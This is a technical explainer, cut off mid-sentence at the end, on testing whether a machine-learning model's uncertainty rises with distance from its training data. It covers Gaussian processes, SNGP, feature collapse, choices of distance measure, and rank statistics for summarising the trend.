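# Testing whether a model's uncertainty grows with distance from its training data

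## What does it mean for uncertainty to grow with distance from the training data?

A machine-learning model that reports uncertainty with its predictions is distance-aware if that uncertainty rises as inputs move further from its training data. Researchers want this property because a trained model returns an answer for any input, and its answer to an unfamiliar input usually looks like any other. NVIDIA's *Uncertainty Quantification*, a guide to the company's software for simulating physical systems, gives the example of a network that learned to predict air pressure on one style of car body. For a different body style, the network returns a plausible pressure field with a much larger error, and nothing in the field indicates the error. An uncertainty estimate that was low for the old body style and high for the new one would show users that the new prediction is less reliable.

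### Uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs

Predictive uncertainty is a number that expresses how uncertain a model's prediction is. For a model that predicts a quantity, such as a pressure, this number is usually the variance, the expected squared deviation from the predicted value. A classifier assigns a probability p to each class, and a common measure of its uncertainty is entropy, the sum of −p log p over the classes. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. With two classes and base-2 logarithms, the maximum is 1 bit.

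Part of this uncertainty is aleatoric: it comes from noise in the outcomes themselves, and more data would not remove it. A fair coin stays unpredictable after a million throws. The rest is epistemic. It comes from lack of data, and more data near the input would reduce it. For variances the two parts add up:

total variance(x) = epistemic variance(x) + noise variance(x)

Only epistemic uncertainty has a general reason to rise with distance, since noise can be high in the middle of the data and low at its edge. Separating the two also takes care. NVIDIA points out that a typical steady airflow simulation has no noise, because a second run on the same car body produces the same field. Any noise term a model fits to such data therefore measures the model's own structural error.

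Researchers also disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, compared 17 methods and noted that the field has no universally accepted definition. Some researchers define it as the spread of the functions that still fit the data. Others define it as the extra error a model makes relative to the best possible prediction, given the one true function. Under the second definition, epistemic uncertainty can be zero in a region with no data if the model happens to guess right there. Distance awareness makes sense only under something like the first definition, which allows a model to be uncertain even where its guess is right.

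An out-of-distribution input is one drawn from a different source than the training data. Such inputs are often far from the training data, but not always. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on white wines, using their chemical measurements, and tested whether epistemic uncertainty could separate red wines from held-out white ones. They measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a random red wine gets a higher uncertainty than a random white one. Distance from the training data, used alone as the score, gave an AUROC of 0.98. When they selected red and white wines at matching distances, this fell to 0.54, close to chance, although a classifier trained on both colors still scored 0.95. A perfectly distance-aware model would therefore barely separate the matched red wines from the white ones.

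Calibration is a separate property again: it is agreement between stated confidence or error size and the observed frequency or size of errors.

### The definition and what it leaves open

The formal definition comes from Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. They call a model's predictive distribution distance-aware if some summary u(x) of it, such as its entropy or variance, satisfies

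u(x) = v(d(x, training data))

where d is the distance between the input x and the training data, and v is a monotonic function.

The equation is meant to describe uncertainty that rises with distance, although "monotonic" alone would also allow a falling or flat curve. *Draining Fictitious Knots* (Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman, 2026) includes the increase in its own definition. Taken literally, the equation also makes uncertainty depend only on distance, so two inputs at the same distance must have the same uncertainty whatever direction they lie in. Few real models could meet that exactly, so a practical test has to settle for something weaker, such as a tendency for uncertainty to rise with distance.

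The word "some" also matters, because a model can have the property in one summary and lack it in another. The definition doesn't specify which distance to use. Liu and colleagues ask only for a "suitable" metric, which for sentences might compare meanings instead of words. They measure the distance from a point to the training set by averaging the squared distances to the training points, while *Distance-Aware Error for Spline Networks* (2025) uses the distance to the nearest training point. The claim that a model is distance-aware is incomplete without a choice of d.

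### One model with the property and one without

The standard example of a distance-aware model is the Gaussian process, which predicts from the similarity between a new input and stored training points. It starts from a probability distribution over functions, in which a function's values at two inputs are strongly correlated when the inputs are close and almost independent when they are far apart. A kernel function sets the correlation. With the common radial basis function kernel and a length scale of 1, the correlation between the values at x and x′ is exp(−(x − x′)²/2).

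Suppose the variance before any data is 1 everywhere, and the model then observes one noise-free outcome at x = 0. The observation removes a share of the variance at x equal to the squared correlation between x and 0, which leaves

variance(x) = 1 − exp(−x²)

The variance is 0 at the training point and rises toward 1 with distance from it. The formula uses the training point's location but not its observed outcome. With only one training point, the average distance to the training data equals the distance to the nearest point, so the example satisfies the definition under either measure.

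Another example is a logistic classifier that gives class A the probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) and was trained only on inputs between −1 and 1. The table compares both models at inputs increasingly far from the training data.

| x | Gaussian process: variance | Logistic classifier: p | Logistic classifier: entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
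| 1 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.06 |

The classifier is most confident where it has no data. Its confidence grows with distance from the decision boundary, the point x = 0 where the two classes are equally likely, and in this example, moving farther from the boundary beyond x = 1 also means moving farther from the training data. In the Gaussian process column, nearly all of the increase happens before x = 2, so a test that used only inputs between 2 and 5 would detect almost no increase, even though the model's uncertainty grows with distance by construction.

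Deep classifiers with an ordinary output layer behave like the logistic classifier, except that the relevant distance from the boundary is in learned features. In networks built from ReLU units, which compute piecewise-linear functions, confidence can come arbitrarily close to 1 because the outermost linear pieces extend forever and the score behind the prediction keeps growing. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reviews this explanation.

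Distance from the boundary is still useful information. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022), the longer journal version of their work, recommends it for finding ambiguous inputs when test data come from the same source as the training data. It recommends distance from the data when a shift is likely and mistakes are dangerous. One formula can combine the two. If a Gaussian process produces the score, with mean m and variance s², then the probability of class A is approximately the logistic function of m/√(1 + λs²), for a constant λ. Close to the data, s² is small, so the probability depends mostly on distance from the boundary. Far from the data, m returns to 0 and the probability returns to one half.

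Many practitioners instead use a deep ensemble, which trains several networks separately and treats their disagreement as the uncertainty. Far from the data, training does little to make the networks' predictions agree, and they often differ. But as NVIDIA notes, the disagreement is computed without reference to the training inputs, so it can stay small on an input unlike anything in the training set. If every network extrapolates with the same false confidence, so does the ensemble. Disagreement can also reflect things that distance misses. In the wine experiment with matched distances, the deep ensemble ranked first of the 17 methods, with an AUROC of 0.67, while two Gaussian-process-based methods that had scored about 0.98 on the full set fell to 0.53 and 0.55.

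### The worst-case argument

The intuitive reason for wanting uncertainty to grow with distance from the training data is that many explanations fit sparse data. Detommaso, Gasparin and colleagues (2022) give this reason in *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors*. Liu and colleagues made a more formal argument that treats prediction as a game against an opponent.

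They consider classification into K classes and divide all possible inputs into a training domain, which supplied the training data, and everything outside it. For a chatbot that answers questions about the weather, sentences on any other subject are outside the domain. The model learns the class probabilities inside the domain from the training data, which don't constrain the probabilities outside it.

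To judge predictions, Liu and colleagues first choose a strictly proper scoring rule, which is a loss whose expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. One example is the log loss, −ln of the probability the model gave to the class that occurred. They reject calibration error because a predictor that ignores its input and always returns the overall class frequencies has a calibration error of zero.

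Liu and colleagues minimize the model's worst-case expected loss. Minimizing the expected loss itself over all inputs would be ideal, but it depends on probabilities outside the training domain, about which the model has no information. In the worst case, the model makes its predictions first, and then an opponent called "nature" chooses the true probabilities outside the domain to maximize the loss.

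Since the domain and its outside do not overlap, the total loss splits into two parts, and the model can minimize each on its own. Inside the domain the learned distribution stands. Outside it, nature puts all the probability on whichever class the model rated least likely. With two classes, a prediction of 0.9 and 0.1 then costs −ln 0.1 = 2.30, while a prediction of 0.5 and 0.5 costs ln 2 = 0.69 whatever nature does. The same holds for K classes: any unequal prediction leaves some class below 1/K, and nature will choose that class. The uniform distribution is therefore the best defense. Put together, the best cautious prediction is

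P(x in domain) × learned distribution + P(x outside domain) × uniform distribution

If the learned distribution gives class A a probability of 0.95, the mixture gives class A a probability of 0.905 when the input has a 0.9 probability of belonging to the training domain, 0.725 when that probability is 0.5, and 0.545 when it is 0.1.

A model that follows this recipe needs to estimate the probability that an input belongs to the training domain. Liu and colleagues conclude that it therefore needs a good notion of distance from the training data, and they call distance awareness a necessary condition for high-quality uncertainty. But they prove only that the domain probability appears in the optimal prediction. It is plausible that this probability falls steadily with some particular distance, but that is a further assumption. For example, an input in the gap between two clusters can be close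 to the average of the training data and belong to neither cluster.

The proof also picks the best prediction separately at each input, which amounts to knowing which side of the line the input falls on. If the forecaster is unsure, the best prediction changes a little. A forecaster who gives the training domain a probability of 0.9, and has to commit to one prediction under log loss, does better in the worst case with 0.855 for class A than with the mixture's 0.905. Both numbers fall toward 0.5 as the probability of the training domain falls, so the forecaster should still be less certain about inputs that are less likely to come from it.

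The argument depends mainly on the assumption that the world is adversarial. The journal version acknowledges this assumption, and also that the uniform prediction is conservative and assumes classes that differ completely in meaning. A classifier trained on trucks should lean toward "truck" when shown a pickup truck, but a uniform prediction would ignore the similarity.

Rocha and colleagues also challenge the same premise, arguing that when a regular law generates the data, data from nearby inputs can determine the answers at distant ones. They tested this on a radial chirp, a synthetic wave pattern. A model that recovered the exact rule could determine the answers to 56.3 percent of the distant queries from the training data alone. Distance-based estimators assigned those queries the highest uncertainty, and ensembles of deep networks were confidently wrong on them.

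This is consistent with the worst-case argument, which does not cover cases where a known law ties far inputs to near ones. But it does show a drawback of caution, because a distance-aware model will be uncertain about some distant inputs that a better model could answer. That caution still seems worthwhile for a model that has not recovered the law and cannot detect whether it has, since the ensembles in the same experiment show what happens without it.

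### Why the property needs its own test

A distance test scores whether a model's uncertainty rises with distance from its training data. Several methods build in this property, called distance awareness, but it can disappear during training or approximation, so these methods still need testing.

The best-known attempt is the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which Liu and colleagues proposed alongside their definition. It replaces a network's output layer with a Gaussian process, which measures distance between the features that the earlier layers compute. That helps only if distant inputs have distant features. Ordinary training can cause feature collapse, where very different inputs have almost the same features, and no output layer can then detect that an input is new. When Liu and colleagues put a Gaussian process on top of an unconstrained network in a two-dimensional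 toy problem, its predictions were still highly confident in some regions away from the data.

SNGP addresses this problem with spectral normalization, which caps how far each layer can stretch its input. In a residual network, where each block adds a correction to its input, a tight enough cap also stops blocks from squeezing distinct inputs together. The method works to a degree. On data where the true uncertainty is known, Wizgall and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.65 between true and estimated epistemic uncertainty for a variant of SNGP, compared with 0.38 for a Gaussian process on features without the cap.

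The theoretical guarantee, though, holds only if no correction stretches distances by a factor of 1 or more. Liu and colleagues capped this factor at 6 for their image classifiers, because tighter caps make convolutional layers less accurate. The theorem therefore does not cover those networks, and only measurement can show whether they kept the property. Even if they did, SNGP captures only one source of uncertainty, and the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that it misses the uncertainty between the different solutions that training could have reached.

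The output layer of SNGP is also an approximation. An exact Gaussian process is too slow for large datasets, so SNGP replaces it with a weighted sum of a fixed number of cosine waves, 1,024 in most of the experiments. Each wave spans the whole input space, so data that reduce uncertainty about the weights in one region reduce it everywhere else too. With enough data, the variance shrinks even in regions that contain no data, a problem called variance starvation. *Efficiently Sampling Functions from Gaussian Process Posteriors* (2020) shows predictions away from the data deteriorating with 2,000 such waves and 1,000 training points, and *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates the loss of uncertainty with 500 waves.

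In the relevance vector machine, an older method, uncertainty shrinks with distance from the training data. The model builds its function from bumps centered on training points. Far from every bump, each function it can represent is close to zero, so it predicts zero with little uncertainty. For example, if the function is a single bump w·exp(−x²/2), centered on a training point at 0, and the weight w has remaining variance c, then the variance at x is c·exp(−x²). At x = 2, the variance is 2 percent of its value at the training point, whereas the variance of the Gaussian process in the table grows with distance. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela analyzed this fault and proposed a repair in *Healing the Relevance Vector Machine through Augmentation*.

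A recent example is DAREK, a method for spline networks, which build a function from one-dimensional curves that meet at chosen training inputs called knots. DAREK computes an error bound for each coordinate separately. With one input coordinate, the bound grows away from the knots, but with two, the bound on the interpolation error can be zero at points that are not knots. If the knots are at (−1, 0) and (1, 2), for example, it is also zero at (−1, 2) and (1, 0), because these points match a knot in each coordinate. Ataei and colleagues, who designed DAREK, call such points fictitious knots. Five knots in two dimensions produce 25 apparent knots, 20 of them fictitious. In the researchers' two-dimensional experiment, DAREK's uncertainty rose away from the nearest real knot at 84 to 87 percent of the test points, compared with 100 percent for a Gaussian process.

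Ordinary training failures can also spoil a model's uncertainty estimates. NVIDIA warns users of its Gaussian process layers that skipping steps of the training recipe makes the variance collapse or diverge, rather than just making it somewhat less accurate. Detommaso and colleagues report that approximate inference can stop Bayesian neural networks, which keep a probability distribution over their weights, from becoming any more uncertain away from the data. A calibration check can miss such failures, because a predictor that always returns the class frequencies is perfectly calibrated yet equally unsure about every input.

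A model can also be distance-aware when its design doesn't suggest it. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) compared Bayesian methods on a toy problem with three clusters of 200 training points each. Two methods that add uncertainty to an already trained network showed the distance-aware pattern, as SNGP did, but without SNGP's changes to the network's structure and training. Because a model's design is a poor guide in both directions, the only way to find out whether it is distance-aware is to measure how its uncertainty changes as inputs move away from the training data.

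## How is the distance of a test input from the training data measured?

A distance test orders its test inputs from near to far, then checks whether uncertainty rises along that order. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that there is no unique distance between two points, or from a new point to a set of training points. A tester therefore has to choose how to measure the distance between two inputs and how to combine many such distances into one number. Either choice can reverse the order of two test inputs, so whether a model passes can depend on the distance measure.

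### The main formulas

Let x be the test input and x₁, …, x_N the training inputs. The usual gap between two inputs is the Euclidean distance ‖x − xᵢ‖, the square root of the summed squared differences between their coordinates. The simplest way to combine the gaps is to keep only the smallest:

nearest-point distance(x) = min over i of ‖x − xᵢ‖

Ataei and colleagues use this distance, measured to the knots of their spline network. Under it, an input is far only if no training point is close. Schultz and colleagues object that an input beside one stray training point then counts as just as near as an input in a crowd of them. Averaging over the k closest training points softens this problem:

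k-nearest distance(x) = (1/k) × sum of the k smallest ‖x − xᵢ‖

With k = 1 this is the nearest-point distance, and with k = N it is the mean distance to all training points. Liu and colleagues average over all training points, using squared distances in their conference paper and plain distances in the journal version. The squared version simplifies to

mean squared distance(x) = ‖x − m‖² + V

where m is the average training input and V is the total variance of the training inputs. Since V is the same for every x, this measure orders inputs only by how far they are from the average training input, even if no training point lies near that average.

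The Mahalanobis distance also starts from the average, but it rescales the gap by the covariance matrix Σ of the training data:

Mahalanobis distance(x) = √((x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m))

An input has a large Mahalanobis distance if it differs from the average in a direction in which the training data vary little. Suppose two features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both at a Euclidean distance of 1.41 from the origin, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.03 and 4.47, because the two features tend to rise and fall together in the training data. For classifiers, a common version computes the average of each class and uses the distance to the nearest one. *MahaVar* (2026) explains that this version assumes the features of every class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance.

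Correcting for correlation between features can greatly strengthen the measured link between distance and error. Askanazi and Grinberg (2024), in *Analysis of machine learning prediction reliability based on sampling distance evaluation*, checked whether prediction errors grow with distance on small data sets from materials science and other fields. On four data sets, the errors at first depended weakly or not at all on distance. The dependence became strong once they decorrelated the features and weighted them by importance, mostly because of the decorrelation. On a forest fire data set nothing helped, probably because the recorded features contain little information about the burned area.

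A density estimate measures how crowded the training data are around x. Kernel density estimation places a small bump K on each training point and averages the bumps:

density(x) = (1/N) × sum of K(x − xᵢ)

An input with low density then counts as far from the training data. Schultz and colleagues first rescale every feature to a standard deviation of 1, because a single bandwidth sets the width of the bumps in all directions. They use Epanechnikov bumps, which drop to exactly zero at the bandwidth. This suits their purpose of separating familiar from unfamiliar materials, but every input more than one bandwidth from all training points gets a density of zero, so a distance test could not rank those inputs by distance.

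*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) analyzes a deeper problem with density, which is that even a perfect density estimate depends on the coordinates that describe the data. Suppose a quantity x between 0 and 1 has density 2x. The value 0.9 then has density 1.8 and the value 0.1 has density 0.2, so 0.1 looks more unusual. If the data record x² instead, both values have density 1. If they record x⁴, the densities are 0.62 and 50, and 0.9 looks more unusual. Distances also depend on coordinates. Recording a length in millimeters instead of meters multiplies the differences between its values by 1,000.

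Chemists often describe a molecule by a fingerprint, a list of bits that each show whether the molecule contains a certain substructure. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of bits set in both divided by the number set in at least one, and 1 minus this similarity serves as a distance. If one molecule has 40 bits set, another has 50, and they share 30, the similarity is 30/60 = 0.5. A test molecule is far from the training data if it shares few substructures with any training molecule. The distance cannot exceed 1, so all molecules that share no substructures with the training set are equally far from it.

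### How the choice changes the order

Suppose half of the training points are at −5 and half at 5. The table compares an input in the empty middle, one on top of a cluster and one just outside a cluster.

| Measure | x = 0 | x = 5 | x = 6 | Farther: 0 or 6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-point distance | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean distance | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Mean squared distance | 25 | 50 | 61 | 6 |
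| Mahalanobis distance, one average | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 6 |
| Gaussian kernel density, bandwidth 1 | 0.0000015 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0 |

When the training data form two separate clusters, the middle of the empty gap between them is closer to the data by mean squared distance than the training points themselves are. Distance to the nearest training point gives the opposite order. Distance to the k nearest points can give either order, depending on k. With ten points in each cluster, it gives the same order as nearest-point distance for any k up to 10, and the same order as mean squared distance at k = 20.

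The same model can therefore pass or fail depending on which distance is used. A Gaussian process with a length scale of 1 and noise-free observations at both clusters has a variance of about 1.00 at x = 0, 0 at x = 5 and 0.63 at x = 6. This agrees with nearest-point distance and contradicts mean distance, so the standard example of a distance-aware model fails Liu and colleagues' definition here. A straight line fitted to the same data agrees with mean distance instead. The variance of its prediction is proportional to the mean squared distance, 25 + x², so it is lowest at x = 0, midway between the clusters.

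Each model passes the test when distance is measured in a way that matches its own assumptions. If the outcome is a straight-line function of x, data on both sides of x = 0 determine the value there. If we don't know that the function is a straight line, nearest-point or k-nearest distance fits the meaning of epistemic uncertainty better, because there are no data near x = 0 and adding some would reduce the uncertainty there.

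### Distances in high dimensions

With many coordinates, distances between random points become almost equal, an effect called concentration. Take two independent points from a standard Gaussian distribution in D dimensions. The difference in each coordinate has variance 2, so the squared distance has mean 2D and standard deviation 2√(2D). Taking the square root halves the relative spread. The distance itself is then about √(2D), with a standard deviation of about 1 whatever the dimension, which gives

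relative spread ≈ 1/√(2D)

This is 7 percent at D = 100 and 0.7 percent at D = 10,000. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) plots 10,000 such distances in 300 dimensions, most of them around 25 and none below 20. Even the nearest training point is then not very near. For 10,000 random points in a 50-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008) reports a median distance of 1.97 from a random query to its nearest point, compared with an average of 2.87 between two points. A little noise can change which training point is nearest and how test inputs with similar distances are ranked.

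Distances can still be useful when they concentrate. The calculation assumes independent coordinates, and *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) shows that distances concentrate more slowly when coordinates depend on each other, as neighboring pixels do. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) points out that, contrary to what the theory suggests, classifiers that label an input using its k nearest training points remain reasonably accurate in high dimensions. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) argues that concentration is the wrong criterion, because neighbors can reflect the true structure of the data even when noise makes up most of the distance.

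How well a distance test detects a novel input depends on how many coordinates are unusual. At D = 10,000, a typical new point from the training distribution is about 141 from a training point, give or take 1. Shifting a test input by half a standard deviation in every coordinate raises this distance to 150, which is easy to detect. Shifting it by five standard deviations in one coordinate raises the distance by only 0.09, which is too small to detect against that variation, even though the coordinate's value may be unlike any in the training data.

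Featureless inputs cause a different problem for Euclidean distance. Le Lan and Dinh note that in high dimensions nearly all points drawn from a standard Gaussian lie about √D from the center, even though the density is highest at the center. When D = 10,000, an input at the center is therefore about 100 from every training point, while a new example from the same distribution is about 141 away. For images, the center might be a gray blur, which would rank as more familiar than a real photograph.

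### Raw inputs or learned features

Shifting a photograph a few pixels to the side changes thousands of pixel values but not its content. Researchers therefore often measure distance between learned features, the numbers that a network computes from the input, usually in its last hidden layer. *Density-Regression* (Bui and Liu, 2024) defines distance awareness in this feature space, as a relation between uncertainty and the mean distance to the training features. *A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) computes the k-nearest distance on both raw inputs and features.

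Measuring distance with the tested model's own features can make the test circular. If the network gives an unusual input almost the same features as a training example, the feature distance is small, so the test counts low uncertainty as correct even though the input is unlike the training data. *ElemeNet* (2026), a paper on models of molecules, adds that feature distance depends entirely on the structure of the learned space and has no formal relation to the size of the error.

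Measuring distance with a separate, pretrained network avoids the circularity. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to sort test sets into near, middle and far groups. They combined four measures of closeness between each test set and the training set. The three measures based on images alone ranked the test sets similarly across three sizes of CLIP, with Spearman rank correlations of at least 0.83. The fourth, which compared images with class names, was unstable, so they never used it by itself. A test set's group could also depend on the training set. Photographs of house numbers, for example, were in the middle group for models trained on the CIFAR image sets and in the far group for models trained on TinyImageNet.

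This method ranks whole test sets by their distance from the training data, which hides differences between individual inputs. The outside network could also miss some differences from the training data, but they wouldn't necessarily be the same ones the tested model misses.

### Feature collapse and its remedies

The circularity is a practical danger because ordinary training can cause feature collapse. A network trained to tell cats from dogs has no reason to keep information that doesn't help with that task, so it can give a picture of a truck almost the same features as a picture of a cat. Feature collapse can't be detected from accuracy alone. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) describes two small networks, trained on a toy data set of two interlocking crescents, that performed equally well even though feature collapse had occurred.

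The main remedy is a bi-Lipschitz constraint, which limits how much the feature map h can shrink or stretch distances:

L₁ × d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ × d(x, x′), with 0 < L₁ < L₂

The lower bound prevents collapse by requiring inputs some distance apart to have features some distance apart. The upper bound stops meaningless changes, such as slight pixel noise, from moving the features far. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (Zhang, Das and Kumar, 2024) compares two ways to impose the constraint. A gradient penalty raises the training loss when features respond too strongly or too weakly to the input, but it requires a lot of extra computation. Spectral normalization, the method in SNGP, requires less computation but works only in residual networks.

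For such networks Liu and colleagues give explicit bounds. If no block's correction stretches distances by more than a factor α below 1, then a network with n blocks has

L₁ = (1 − α)ⁿ and L₂ = (1 + α)ⁿ

With ten blocks and α = 0.5, the network may shrink one distance to a thousandth and stretch another by a factor of 58. One input could therefore be 50,000 times as far from a training point as another and still end up closer to it in feature space. Even with α = 0.1, the bounds allow the order to reverse for distances that differ by a factor of up to 7. The theorem rules out mapping two different inputs to the same features, but it gives only a weak guarantee about the order of distances, which a distance test depends on.

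The theorem also requires as many features as input coordinates. Most networks compress their inputs, and Liu and colleagues say that strict preservation of distance is "both impossible and likely undesirable" in practice. SNGP normalizes only the convolutions, so other layers can break the bound. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) found that batch normalization layers, which rescale features during training, stretched distances by a factor of up to about 12. The constraint also requires choosing an input distance d to preserve, which *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes is difficult for high-dimensional data. If d is pixel distance, distances between features will have the same faults as pixel distance, even if the constraint holds perfectly.

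In experiments, *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that the constraints reduced collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. Training the network to reconstruct its input from its features did not prevent collapse.

Zhang and colleagues argue that small Lipschitz constants make collapse worse because they force the features of Gaussian inputs to cluster around their mean. Small constants do reduce the absolute spread of the features, but so does dividing every feature by ten, which leaves the order of all distances unchanged. The theorem they cite limits only how much the network can stretch distances, so it does not show that familiar and unfamiliar inputs become harder to separate.

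Training for accuracy can make a classifier worse at detecting novel inputs. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) added a loss that pulls the features of each class closer together in an image classifier. Accuracy improved, but the average AUROC for detecting out-of-distribution images fell from 0.948 to 0.937. The drop is small and comes from one architecture and one training set.

### Which feature distances track novelty

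Recent comparisons tend to favor nearest neighbors over Mahalanobis distance. *COMBOOD* (2026) found that, on last-hidden-layer features of image classifiers, a nearest-neighbor method detected unfamiliar images more accurately than a Mahalanobis method, whether the images were similar to the training data or very different. *MIST* (2025) tested a network that estimates how strongly two variables depend on each other, and found that the average distance to the nearest reference data sets predicted the network's errors better than Mahalanobis distance or distance to the center. Nearest-neighbor methods probably do better because they don't assume the data has a particular shape, while Mahalanobis distance needs the data to form roughly Gaussian clusters.

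Real features often violate that assumption. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) shows that the lengths of feature vectors vary much more than the Gaussian model predicts, and that the distance is strongly correlated with length. Novel inputs with short feature vectors therefore get small distances, as if they were similar to the training data. Scaling every vector to length 1 before computing the distance largely fixes this.

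Mahalanobis distance can still work well. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) tested an image search system with many kinds of image changes and counted the failures each kind caused. The failure count had a Spearman correlation of 0.67 with Mahalanobis distance and 0.47 with ensemble disagreement. For molecules, however, *ElemeNet* found that ensemble variance ranked errors better than feature distance did.

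These results conflict partly because the features differ. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) found that no detection method performed consistently across pretrained image models, and that each variant's success depended on how the features were arranged within and between classes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier could predict which detectors would do well on a new network from the geometry of its training features alone. A distance's success on one model is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

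Some studies test whether a measure detects novel inputs, while others test whether it predicts error. Detecting novelty only requires separating inputs into two groups, and a measure that predicts error well may respond to noise or difficulty as well as to distance. Success on either test doesn't prove that the measure orders inputs correctly from near to far, because there is no true order to compare it with.

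### Orderings that need no distance formula

Many tests change the inputs in steps instead of calculating a distance. In image benchmarks, testers often add blur, noise or fog at increasing severity and expect uncertainty to rise at each step. The steps are easy to understand, but they are not comparable between corruptions, so heavy blur may be a smaller change than light fog. Blurred test images may also be close to the training data if it included blurred images. For some corruptions, distance even falls as severity rises. For example, fading a photograph toward the average training image makes it less recognizable at every step but reduces its mean squared distance to the training data. Strong corruption also removes information about the correct answer, which may raise uncertainty regardless of distance.

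Rotation has a similar weakness, because a larger angle doesn't always move a digit farther from the training data. Handwritten digits look less like the training digits at first as they are turned, but at 180 degrees an 8 looks like an 8 again and a 6 looks like a 9.

Another approach is to leave a group out of training and treat it as far, though the group may not be far from the remaining data. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran more than 700 tests of this kind, for example removing all materials that contain a certain chemical element. To check whether the removed materials were unfamiliar, they projected the model's features onto a plane and estimated the density of the training data around each material. When they held out structures with five or more elements, 92 percent were in regions that the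 training data covered. When they held out materials containing oxygen, 87 percent were outside those regions, and the model's predictions for them were almost useless. The projection may distort some distances, but the difference in coverage between the two groups is large and matches the model's errors. A distance test that used the five-element group as its far set could fail a good model for being confident on inputs that are close to its training data.

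If the data have no natural groups, a clustering algorithm can create them. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) split each class of colored handwritten digits into eight clusters using features from a pretrained network, then trained on one set of clusters and tested on the others. The sets are numbered by cluster size, so a tester still needs a formula to order them by distance. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), a study of programs written by neural networks, includes a useful check, a plot of the distance from every test item to its nearest training item. The distances were close to zero for the sets meant to be familiar and clearly higher for the sets meant to be new.

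Testers can also train a model on older data and test it on newer data. This resembles how people use models, but newer data isn't always farther from the training data. If a model of electricity demand is trained on data from January to June, the following December may resemble its training data more than October does. The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change while the inputs stay the same. For example, prices might double for identical houses, and a model whose inputs describe only the houses can't detect the change.

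### Choosing a distance before seeing the results

The tester should choose the distance measure before computing any uncertainties, because the choice can determine whether a model passes. The choice should be based first on knowledge of the subject, so that two inputs count as close if an expert would expect the outcome at one to be informative about the other. For tables of measurements, a reasonable default is the k-nearest distance on rescaled and decorrelated features, with a small k. For images and text, it is usually better to compute this distance on length-normalized features from a separate pretrained network than on raw inputs.

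The distance used in the test should not be part of any method under test. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training* (2026) describes a method that turns k-nearest feature distance into a variance with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls. The method's uncertainty cannot decrease as that distance grows, so it would be certain to pass a test that used the same distance and the same k. The same problem arises, less severely, when a tester compares a Gaussian process with other models using the distance in the process's own kernel. Ataei and colleagues' definition allows each method its own natural distance, but their measurements use Euclidean distance for all methods so that the scores are comparable.

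Several checks require only the inputs. The tester can compare test distances with the distances between training points and their neighbors. This shows whether the test covers the edge of the data, where uncertainty should start to rise, or only the distant region where a Gaussian process's uncertainty is already at its maximum. Removing a random half of the training set and ranking the test inputs by distance again shows whether the order is stable. The tester can also rank them with a second plausible distance measure. If the two rankings largely agree, the result is unlikely to depend on the choice of measure. If they disagree, the tester should report both results. The inputs whose ranks differ most, such as those in the empty space between two clusters, are worth examining one by one.

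## Which single numbers show whether uncertainty rises with distance?

Once every test input has a distance and an uncertainty, a tester can summarize in one number how consistently the two rise together. The usual statistics depend only on the order of the values, so they measure whether farther inputs tend to have higher uncertainty but not how much higher. Different statistics can give quite different scores for the same data, and the same model can score well on one set of test inputs and badly on another.

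### The main statistics

Suppose a model gives these uncertainties to six test inputs:

| Distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Rank of uncertainty | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

Uncertainty rises overall, but it falls between distances 2 and 3 and again between distances 4 and 5.

Spearman correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, computed on ranks instead of the values themselves. It runs from −1, when uncertainty always falls with distance, to 1, when it always rises. As *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) notes, it has a simple form when no two values are equal. For n inputs,

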